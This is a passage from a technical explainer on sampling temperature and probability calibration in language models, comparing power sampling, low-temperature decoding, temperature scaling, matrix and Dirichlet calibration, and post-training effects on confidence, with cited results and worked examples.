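| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 7.1 | −0.7 |

Power sampling did best in all nine of Karan and Du's comparisons, but ordinary low-temperature sampling achieved about two thirds of its total gain over T = 1 with much less compute. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as low-temperature sampling for a typical MATH500 answer.

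Zhou and colleagues averaged eight runs and found smaller advantages in eight of the nine cases, with none on GPQA. Some of their settings differed, such as using β = 5 on HumanEval and allowing longer answers on GPQA. I give their averages more weight, especially on GPQA, where a single run over 198 questions has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points.

Some of Karan and Du's T = 1 scores also look doubtful. They report identical scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on both HumanEval and GPQA, and nearly identical ones on MATH500. Zhou and colleagues got 50.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 but only 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. If 35.9% is closer to the truth, Karan and Du understated how much a lower temperature helps Qwen2.5-7B.

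### How much ordinary temperature affects accuracy

Small risks add up over a long answer, which probably explains much of the gain from low temperature. Suppose an answer has 600 tokens, and at each step the right token has probability 0.999 and a token that would ruin the answer has probability 0.001. The chance of never sampling a ruinous token is about 55% at T = 1 and about 99.9% at T = 0.5. Real mistakes are less simple because many tokens can be acceptable and a model can sometimes recover from a bad one.

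The gain is much smaller for models trained further after learning to predict text. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 39.0% to 63.1%. For the version trained further to follow instructions, the MATH500 score rose only from 73.1% to 75.4%, and the GPQA score fell slightly, from 35.9% to 35.1%.

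Low temperature can also reduce accuracy. Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with rewards for correct mathematical answers. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.2% at T = 1 to 41.2% at T = 0.25, while its HumanEval score stayed at 52.4%. They suggest that the training had already sharpened the model's token distributions. That would explain why a lower temperature doesn't help, but not why the MATH500 score fell by 8 percentage points. The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general rule.

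A lower temperature does not always improve more open-ended answers either. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares responses to everyday requests, Karan and Du found that low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29 but raised the scores of the other two models.

### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm reaches the power distribution if it runs long enough, but ten attempts per block may be far too few. Zhou and colleagues point out that an early choice, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, can determine most of what follows. To reconsider a choice at token 10 of a 600-token answer, the program has to restart at or before token 10. A randomly chosen restart position falls that early only about once in 60 attempts, so most attempts rewrite only later details.

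They therefore made restarts more likely where next-token entropy rises sharply. To check that these positions matter, they regenerated answers to MATH500 questions 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers divided by 16 was 0.63 after the sharpest rises in entropy and 0.47 after the smallest. Their revised sampler kept the same target distribution and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

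Talwar and colleagues are more critical. They ran a sampler like Karan and Du's for 400 steps and found that, as β increased, it got stuck on high-probability texts instead of moving between alternatives. They argue that it behaves like a simple search for more likely text, because the proposal term q has little effect on acceptance. That explanation fits proposals at T = 1 better than Karan and Du's own setup, which uses T = 1/β. At that temperature, the q terms cancel most of the likelihood terms, so they can't be negligible. The slow movement between alternatives is still a problem, and it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found.

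Talwar and colleagues also examined Power-SMC, a faster sampler from another group. It extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each one, and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. With 64 partial texts, the weights became so unequal within 64 tokens that the set was equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted texts. By the end, there were only six distinct beginnings among the texts.

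For comparison, they tried a cruder method that isn't designed to match the power distribution. It generates 16 texts at T = 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and replaces the rest with copies of them. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in percent at β = 4. The last column is for models that Talwar and colleagues trained to approximate the power distribution directly.

| Model | T = 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keeping the likeliest texts | Trained towards the power distribution |
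|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | Training failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

Keeping the most likely texts recovered at least 80% of Power-SMC's advantage over low-temperature sampling for each model. But on GPQA, where Power-SMC had little advantage to recover, this method scored below ordinary low-temperature sampling for all three models.

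Choosing among finished texts is less effective than power sampling. When Talwar and colleagues generated several complete answers at T = 0.25 and took the one with the highest average log-probability per token, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.2% on MATH500, about halfway between its scores with low temperature and with Power-SMC. Ji and colleagues found that choosing the likeliest of 32 finished answers gave 65.0% for the same model, against 70.6% for Karan and Du's power sampler. Zhou and colleagues' power sampler scored higher than selection at T = 1 in all six comparisons and higher than selection at low temperature in five of six, even though selection was given at least as many tokens.

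Most of the gain on mathematics therefore comes from selection during generation, not from selection among finished answers. The models in the table's last column give mixed evidence on whether a closer match to the power distribution would help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the best result of any method, and its GPQA score reached 41.0%, compared with 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC. The original Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were much too short.

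Short texts have an advantage because every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token text is about 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token text. At β = 4, which raises each text's probability to the fourth power, the ratio is about 3 × 10^16. At T = 1, long texts can make up for their lower individual probabilities because there are many more of them, but this is far harder at β = 4. An imperfect sampler may avoid the problem because it doesn't find the short texts, so getting closer to the power distribution doesn't guarantee better answers.

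### Variety, voting and repetition

People who raise the temperature often want different ideas or several independent attempts at a problem. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 2024 experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found only a very weak correlation between temperature and creativity.

Ji and colleagues measured variety by sampling eight answers to each of 100 MATH500 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and checking how often the final answers repeated. The share of duplicates was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their power sampler and 83.3% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Duplicates aren't always a fault, since a model that was always right would also repeat its final answers.

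Variety matters when a program takes a majority vote among several answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) replaced ordinary sampling with power sampling at β = 4 before voting. Across three models and three sets of problems, accuracy fell in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

This can happen with the texts AC, BD and BE. Suppose BD and BE both reach the right answer, while AC reaches a wrong one. At T = 1, the right answer has 60% of the probability and usually wins a large vote. In the power distribution at β = 4, AC alone has about 61%, so the wrong answer usually wins. Token-level temperature at the same β gives the right answer about 84%. Token-level temperature changes the order of the texts, but it gives the better result here because two less likely texts share the right answer.

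Yang and colleagues found that power sampling could raise the total probability of correct texts while raising the probability of the strongest wrong answer by even more. This made a single sample more likely to be right but a majority vote more likely to be wrong. The same β also changed the probabilities far more on some problems than on others, because the differences in log-probability between texts vary by problem.

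Low temperatures can also make it harder for a model to stop repeating itself. Suppose a model has begun to repeat a ten-token phrase, and at each step the next token of the phrase has probability 0.9 at T = 1 and one alternative has 0.1. The chance of repeating the whole phrase is about 35% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding repeats it every time, until the growing context changes which token ranks first.

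## How is a temperature fitted, and which calibration methods keep the ranking?

People who generate text usually choose a temperature by hand. To calibrate a model, they fit one to data instead:

1. Set aside a calibration set of examples with known answers that the model did not see in training. For next-token prediction, any fresh text will do, because the token that comes next is the answer.
2. Run the model once on each example and save the logits. The weights stay as they are.
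3. Find the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the saved logits.
4. Divide by that T on new inputs.

The fitted T is right only for new inputs that resemble the calibration set. Guo and colleagues assume that the two sets of inputs come from the same distribution.

### The condition at the minimum

With β = 1/T, the average cross-entropy over n examples is

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [log Zᵢ(β) − β zᵢ*]

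where zᵢ* is the logit of the right answer in example i, and Zᵢ(β) is the sum of exp(β × logit) over all the options. The derivative of log Zᵢ(β) is the mean logit under the tempered distribution. If we write that mean as Eᵢ(β), then

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Eᵢ(β) − zᵢ*]

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero. At that point, the average logit expected under the tempered probabilities equals the average logit of the right answers. If the expected logit is higher, the model is overconfident and T should go up. At the fitted T, the model's average entropy, which measures its uncertainty, also equals its average cross-entropy loss.

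Suppose a model answers two-option questions, always gives its answer a probability of 90%, and is right on 70% of them. The gap between its two logits is ln 9, about 2.197, so we can set them to 2.197 and 0. The right answers have an average logit of 0.7 × 2.197 ≈ 1.54, while the expected logit at T = 1 is 0.9 × 2.197 ≈ 1.98. The two agree when the model's confidence is 70%, which requires a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.847. So

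T = ln 9 / ln(7/3) ≈ 2.59

Cross-entropy falls from about 0.765 to 0.611. Accuracy stays at 70%, because no answer changes.

The remaining 0.611 is refinement error, the loss left over when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. Temperature can't reduce it because, with two options, cases with equal confidence stay equal and cases with different confidence stay different. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) concludes that any improvement in expected loss must then come entirely from better calibration, so here temperature can reduce only the other 0.154, the calibration error.

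A single temperature cannot always correct every confidence, even with two options. Suppose that half the questions are like those above, and on the other half the model gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. The fitted T is about 2.44. It lowers the 90% confidences to 71%, which is close to right, but it also lowers the already correct 60% confidences to 54%. The average loss still falls, from 0.719 to 0.646.

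### When the fit fails

The second derivative of the loss with respect to β is the average variance of the logits under the tempered distributions. A variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex and has no false minimum. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in ten iterations of a standard optimizer, but their original code sometimes stopped at the wrong temperature. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that this code raised average cross-entropy by 0.028 over 1,365 experiments, while another implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the problem.

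A convex loss need not have a minimum at a finite, positive T. Mattei and Loureiro state that a unique minimum exists whenever the model gets at least one calibration example wrong. Such an error makes the loss grow without limit as T approaches 0. But a minimum at a finite T also requires the average logit of the right answers to exceed the plain average over all options. If the model in the example were right on only 40% of questions, this condition would fail (0.88 against 1.10). The loss would keep falling towards ln 2 as T rose, and a fitting program would return the highest temperature it allowed. The best β would be negative, which would reverse every answer.

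If the model answers every calibration question correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fit pushes the model's confidence to 100%. That is right only if the model never errs. A model that gives 90% and is right 90% of the time needs no correction, but it has about a 35% chance of answering every question correctly in a ten-question calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T ≥ 1, so that the fit can never raise confidence, or adding a little smoothing. One old rule treats ten right answers out of ten as a success rate of 11/12, which gives a T of about 0.92 for this model.

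Small calibration sets also make the fitted temperature imprecise. In the example where the model is right on 70% of questions, moving the measured accuracy up or down by one standard error changes T to about 2.0 or 3.4 with 100 questions, and to about 2.4 or 2.8 with 1,000.

### From Cox to neural networks

Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether the probabilities from a two-option model were calibrated. A fitted β of 1 meant that they were. Cox wrote that the probabilities "vary too much" if β is between 0 and 1, and don't vary enough if it is above 1. The model that gives 90% and is right 70% of the time has a fitted β of 0.39. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

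In 1999 John Platt introduced a way to get probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers that produce a score but no probability. His method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, and turns each score z into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))). If a is positive, all cases stay in the same order from least to most likely "yes". But b moves the score at which "no" becomes "yes". With a = 1, a case with a score of 0.3 has a 57% probability of "yes" if b = 0, but 45% if b = −0.5.

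Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling to neural networks in 2017 and compared it with two larger extensions of Platt scaling. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. The table gives some of their results in percent. The classifiers are image and text models from 2017 or earlier, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to those of current language models.

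| Test set (classes) | Calibration error before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 27.83 | 38.77 |
| Bird species (200) | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 22.54 | 29.51 |
| ImageNet photographs (1,000) | 6.28 | 1.99 | 2.24 | No result | 22.57 | No result |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 6.21 | 6.42 |
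| 20 News articles (20) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 20.06 | 22.00 |
| Reuters articles (8) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 2.97 | 3.52 |
| Film reviews (5) | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 49.50 | 48.51 |

Temperature scaling left the number of wrong answers unchanged in every case. It lowered calibration error on all of these sets except Reuters, where the error was already small. Matrix scaling can reproduce the effect of any temperature, so its poor results come from overfitting. For CIFAR-100 it had 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 images, and on ImageNet it did not converge. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), compares matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network.

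Training a network with cross-entropy can make it overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that late in one network's training on CIFAR-100, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on them got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and that confidence does not carry over to new examples. Fitting a temperature with the same loss on fresh data corrects the overall scale of the logits, and one parameter leaves little room for overfitting.

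### What each method keeps

In *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) define an order-preserving function as one whose outputs have the same ranking as its inputs, including ties. They show that a calibration method keeps the top k predictions, for every k, if and only if it has this property. The table groups the main methods by what they are guaranteed to keep within a single context.

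| Method | New logit of token i | Certain to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | zᵢ / T | Ranking, ties, proportions between gaps |
| Input-dependent temperature | zᵢ / T(context) | Ranking, ties, proportions between gaps |
| One increasing function for all tokens | f(zᵢ) | Ranking, ties |
| General order-preserving function | Depends on all logits | Ranking, ties |
| Vector scaling | vᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | None of these |
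| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ | None of these |
| Dirichlet calibration | Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log pⱼ + bᵢ | None of these |

Input-dependent temperature uses a different T for each context. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) describes a version in which a small neural network computes T from the logits. This could correct the confidences on the mixed set of questions above by using T = 2.59 where the model gives 90% and T = 1 where it gives 60%. But it can reorder confidences across contexts, even with two options. For example, using T = 10 where the model gives 90% would lower that confidence to 55%, below the unchanged 60%.

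An increasing function f, applied to each logit, can fix the same questions without a separate temperature for each. If the lower logit is always 0, f must keep 0 and 0.405 unchanged and move 2.197 to 0.847. No single temperature can do that, because it divides both gaps by the same number. Rahimi and colleagues prove that if a continuous order-preserving function adjusts each token's logit independently of the others, it must use the same increasing f for every token.

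Rahimi and colleagues also give a recipe for every continuous order-preserving function. It sorts the logits, replaces each gap between neighbours with a new one, adds the gaps back up and returns the tokens to their original positions. Positive gaps must stay positive and zero gaps must stay zero. For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Changing the gaps from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2 gives logits of 2.5, 2 and 0, which halves the gap between A and B but keeps A first. A small network can learn the new gaps from the calibration set. Rahimi and colleagues report better calibration on several measures with such functions than with temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration.

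Ensemble temperature scaling also gains flexibility, by averaging the tempered, original and uniform distributions with weights that add up to 1. The tempered and original distributions rank the tokens in the same order, and the uniform distribution adds the same amount to every token, so the mixture keeps that order unless all the weight is on the uniform distribution.

Vector scaling can change the ranking because it can multiply each token's logit by a different number. If tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them by 0.5, 1.5 and 1 gives 1, 1.5 and 0, which puts B ahead of A. Matrix scaling also lets one token's logit affect another's. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, which applies matrix scaling to log-probabilities instead of logits, so adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change its output.

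Temperature scaling can change the ranking if different options get different temperatures. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes fitting a separate temperature for each answer position, because a model's choice may depend on the order in which the options appear. If two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and their temperatures are 1 and 2, the new probabilities are about 0.49 and 0.51, so the second option now ranks first. The user may want this change if the model favours the first position for no good reason.

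### The only linear method that keeps the top answer

Vector and matrix scaling are linear in the sense that they multiply the logits by a matrix W and add a vector b. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a method of this form keeps the top prediction for every possible set of logits only if it is temperature scaling. With three tokens, the proof goes as follows:

1. Set all the logits to 0. The tokens are tied, so they must still be tied afterwards. The output is just b, so all the offsets are equal, and equal offsets cancel in the softmax.
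2. Set the logits of A, B and C to 1, 0 and 1. A and C tie for first place, so their new logits must be equal. Now raise B's logit to 1. All three tokens tie, so A and C must still be equal. B's logit therefore adds the same amount to A as it does to C.
3. The same argument works for the other tokens. Each token's logit adds one shared amount to every new logit, plus an extra amount to its own.
4. With all the logits at 1, the three-way tie means that this extra weight is the same for every token. Call it β. Each new logit is then β times the old one plus a term that all tokens share, and the shared term cancels in the softmax.
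5. With logits of 1, 0 and 0, A must stay on top, so β is positive.

The proof uses exact ties, but it holds however a program handles them. A linear function is continuous, so if it preserves the top token whenever one token is even slightly ahead, it must also preserve ties.

Mattei and Loureiro extend the result to Dirichlet calibration. The extension holds for three or more options but not for two, because log-probabilities can't take every combination of values. Suppose we keep the log-probability of option 1, double that of option 2 and add ln 2 to it. A 50–50 prediction stays at 50–50, and the more probable option always remains more probable. But 90% for option 1 becomes about 98%, while 90% for option 2 becomes about 94%. No temperature can produce this difference, because a temperature treats the two options alike.

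The theorem covers every possible set of logits, but a real test set contains only some of them, so a fitted matrix might change no answers in a particular test. The theorem rules out any linear method that is both more flexible than temperature scaling and certain to keep the answers. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, identifies the main difficulty in designing a calibrator as preserving the order without ending up with temperature scaling again. With three or more options, only a nonlinear function can do this.

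### Closest to the original

Temperature scaling also changes a distribution as little as possible for the entropy it reaches, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We can see why by writing out the divergence of a distribution q from the original p:

KL(q‖p) = −H(q) − Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

When the entropy H(q) is fixed, minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of log pᵢ. Maximizing that average, with a Lagrange multiplier to hold the entropy fixed, makes q proportional to p^β.

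For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the distribution at T = 2 is 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and its divergence from the original distribution is 0.067. Probabilities of 0.526, 0.237 and 0.237 have the same entropy but a larger divergence, 0.098. Mattei and Loureiro note that temperature scaling generally does not give the closest distribution under other measures of distance.

Guo and colleagues prove that temperature scaling has the highest total entropy over the calibration set of all the ways to assign probabilities that make the expected logit match the average logit of the right answers. Its probabilities are as spread out as they can be while matching that one average from the data.

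Neither result shows that the tempered probabilities are correct. The smallest change that reaches a given entropy may still be the wrong one, and a single T may give some contexts too much entropy and others too little, as it did with the 90% and 60% questions.

### The best correction is usually a curve

Berta and colleagues worked out the ideal correction for a simple case. Suppose a classifier gives each question a single logit z for "yes" against "no", and that these logits follow one bell curve when "yes" is right and another when "no" is right. The true probability of "yes" is then

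1 / (1 + exp(−(az² + bz + c)))

Temperature scaling can change only b, so it is exactly right only when a and c are both zero. For a to be zero, the two bell curves must have the same width. If "yes" and "no" are right equally often, c is then zero only when the curves are centred at equal distances on either side of 0. Berta and colleagues see no reason to expect this in practice.

For example, let "yes" questions have an average logit of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and "no" questions an average of −2 with a standard deviation of 2, in equal numbers. Then a = −0.375, b = 2.5 and c ≈ −0.81, which gives:

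| Logit | Model's probability of "yes" | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.309 |
| 3.33 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.910 |

As the logit increases, the true probability of "yes" rises, peaks at a logit of about 3.33 and then falls, because the logits of the "no" questions are more spread out and make up a larger share of the extreme values. The best correction here therefore changes the order of the questions. It also changes the answer for logits between 0 and 0.34, where the model answers "yes" although "no" is more likely. Changing these answers raises accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, an improvement that a method can't make if it must keep every answer.

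Berta and colleagues also compared methods on predictions from ordinary data tables. Over 2,184 two-option experiments, cross-entropy fell by an average of 0.0142 with a temperature alone, 0.0154 with an added offset and 0.0181 with the full curve. With more than two classes, the results depended on how well each method avoided overfitting:

| Method | Average change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.0148 |
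| Vector scaling | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling with structured penalties | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling with structured penalties | −0.0210 |

The structured versions fit a temperature first and then penalize any departure from it. The penalties increase with the number of parameters and decrease with the amount of calibration data, so with little data the result stays close to temperature scaling.

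The advantage of structured matrix scaling over temperature scaling varies widely between networks. For ResNet-110, a deep network, on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered cross-entropy by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling by 0.608. For the much older and smaller LeNet-5, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273. The ResNet result agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, because the network's main fault was the overall scale of its logits, which one number can correct.

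*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. Structured matrix scaling came first overall for problems with several classes, while ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling. Even when the answers don't need to stay the same, preserving order can still help guard against overfitting, especially when calibration data are scarce. A general-purpose learning program used as a calibrator gave better results when it was required to keep the original order.

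CalArena did not include language models, so its rankings of calibration methods may not hold for them. The number of options probably matters a lot. On four-option exam questions, matrix scaling has only 20 parameters, and a few hundred questions might be enough to fit them with suitable penalties. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have about 2.5 billion parameters.

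## Can one temperature undo what post-training does to a language model's confidence?

A base model is trained only to predict text. Most models people chat with have had further training, called post-training, to make them follow instructions, suit human preferences or solve problems that a program can check. This often makes them overconfident. If post-training only multiplied every gap between logits by the same number, one temperature would undo it exactly. In some tests, one temperature corrects most of the overconfidence, but a temperature fitted on one kind of text can make calibration worse on another.

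### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

Next-token calibration means that a model's next-token probabilities match how often those tokens come next. For a multiple-choice question with lettered options, this is enough to calibrate the model's confidence in its answer, because the answer is a single token. For an open question, no single next-token probability gives the model's confidence in an answer, because the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

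Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead measured confidence in meanings. Like Lamb and colleagues, they sampled answers and grouped them by meaning. They drew 50 answers per question at T = 1 and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers say Paris, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often the largest group is right.

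Developers train base models on tokens, so it isn't obvious that these groups should come out calibrated.

### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% on its leading answer, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text that gives the leading answer by 9/14 (about 0.64) and renormalizing would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the average cross-entropy by about 0.023 nats per question. Training adjusts the model to reduce cross-entropy, so a well-trained base model shouldn't have many such improvements left.

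Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the confidences are perfectly calibrated if and only if the loss can't be lowered by an adjustment that depends on the confidence and raises or lowers the probabilities of all the texts in the leading group together. The rest of their argument is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they can prove only weaker versions of that assumption.

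An adjustment to whole answers is not always easy to learn, because the model has to make it one token at a time. To multiply the weight of the leading answer by c, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token v by

1 + (c − 1) g(v)

and renormalize, where g(v) is the probability that the text will end up giving the leading answer if v comes next. With c = 0.64, a token that is certain to lead to that answer gets a factor of 0.64, a token that leads there half the time gets 0.82, and a token that rules it out gets 1. The model therefore needs a good estimate of g from the very first token. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes a page of working.

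Rescaling all the logits is a simpler adjustment than any of these, so if pretraining does make the easy improvements, a base model's fitted temperature should be close to 1 on text like its training data.

The same reasoning explains why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models usually aren't. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on fresh text and stop training before it rises. With classifiers, developers care about the number of wrong answers and often keep training while the loss gets worse.

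Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward, doesn't push the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right. Suppose answer A is right in 70% of cases that look alike to the model, and B in the other 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A 70% and B 30%. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, that split earns 0.58 on average, but giving A 100% earns 0.70, the highest average possible.

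### Where calibration holds and where it breaks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in over 650 experiments on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after reasoning step by step.

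Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments with short answers, whether phrases or sentences. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, even though they got far fewer questions right.

Base models became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. Their most common final answer on GSM8K was nearly always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 60%, but it should be close to 100% if the answer is almost certainly right. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject wasn't the cause.

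To check the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the add-on did this well, the model was also better calibrated.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The kind of training seems to matter. One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on example answers with cross-entropy, and that second version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only one family of models. The paper's abstract claims that reinforcement learning "systematically"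 breaks calibration, but its main text claims only that post-training can break it, which fits the evidence better.

These results suggest that a single temperature is unlikely to work for every dataset. When post-trained models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Raising the temperature would generally reduce the overconfidence on OpenMathInstruct-2 but worsen the underconfidence on GSM8K.

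### The case for one temperature

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) reports the best-known successful repair. The paper is mostly about base models with up to 52 billion parameters, which were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues also ran a "quick experiment" on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

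If a temperature of 2.5 exactly reversed the effect of RLHF, the training would have multiplied every log-odds by 2.5. Where the base model gave two options 70% and 30%, the trained model would give them about 89% and 11%. Consistent with this, Kadavath and colleagues mention that in earlier tests for gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. Even base models make some errors of this kind. When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their largest model chose it too rarely. Temperature divides every option's logit by the same number, so correcting a bias against one option requires adding an offset to its logit, as vector scaling does.

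A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's probabilities. They also fitted temperatures to the confidences of several chat models. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduced the calibration error from 0.140 to 0.097 on TriviaQA, but the error was still 0.317, down from 0.451, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

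Part of the remaining error probably comes from how the researchers measured confidence. They had no access to most of the models' logits, so they sampled ten answers and took the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence. If all ten agree, the confidence is 100%, and temperature scaling can't change it because 1 raised to any power is still 1. A temperature applied to the logits could have lowered many of these confidences.

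### A different temperature for each token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that one temperature fails because most tokens in ordinary text aren't answers. A temperature fitted to whole responses mostly reflects how well the model predicts grammar and common phrases, but users care about the few tokens that state a fact.

Their method adds one layer to the model, which takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a separate temperature for each next-token distribution. As with any input-dependent temperature, the token ranking within each context stays the same. They trained the layer on a general set of instructions and answers, then tested it on three other sets of questions. The table gives the calibration error.

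| Model | Questions | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
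| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

The adaptive method has the lowest error in every row, but this is partly because Xie and colleagues also changed the loss. Where the model's top token is wrong, their loss pulls the distribution towards uniform instead of towards the right token. With two more usual losses, the adaptive method's error for Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU was 0.226 and 0.149 instead of 0.125. As they raised the weight of this pull from 0.1 to 0.6, the error on MMLU fell from 0.197 to 0.113. They settled on 0.5 because results on TriviaQA began to get worse, so the test questions had some influence on the setting.

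A lower calibration error doesn't always mean better confidences. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, it was 0.200 with the adaptive method and 0.185 with a single temperature.

### Moving a temperature to new questions

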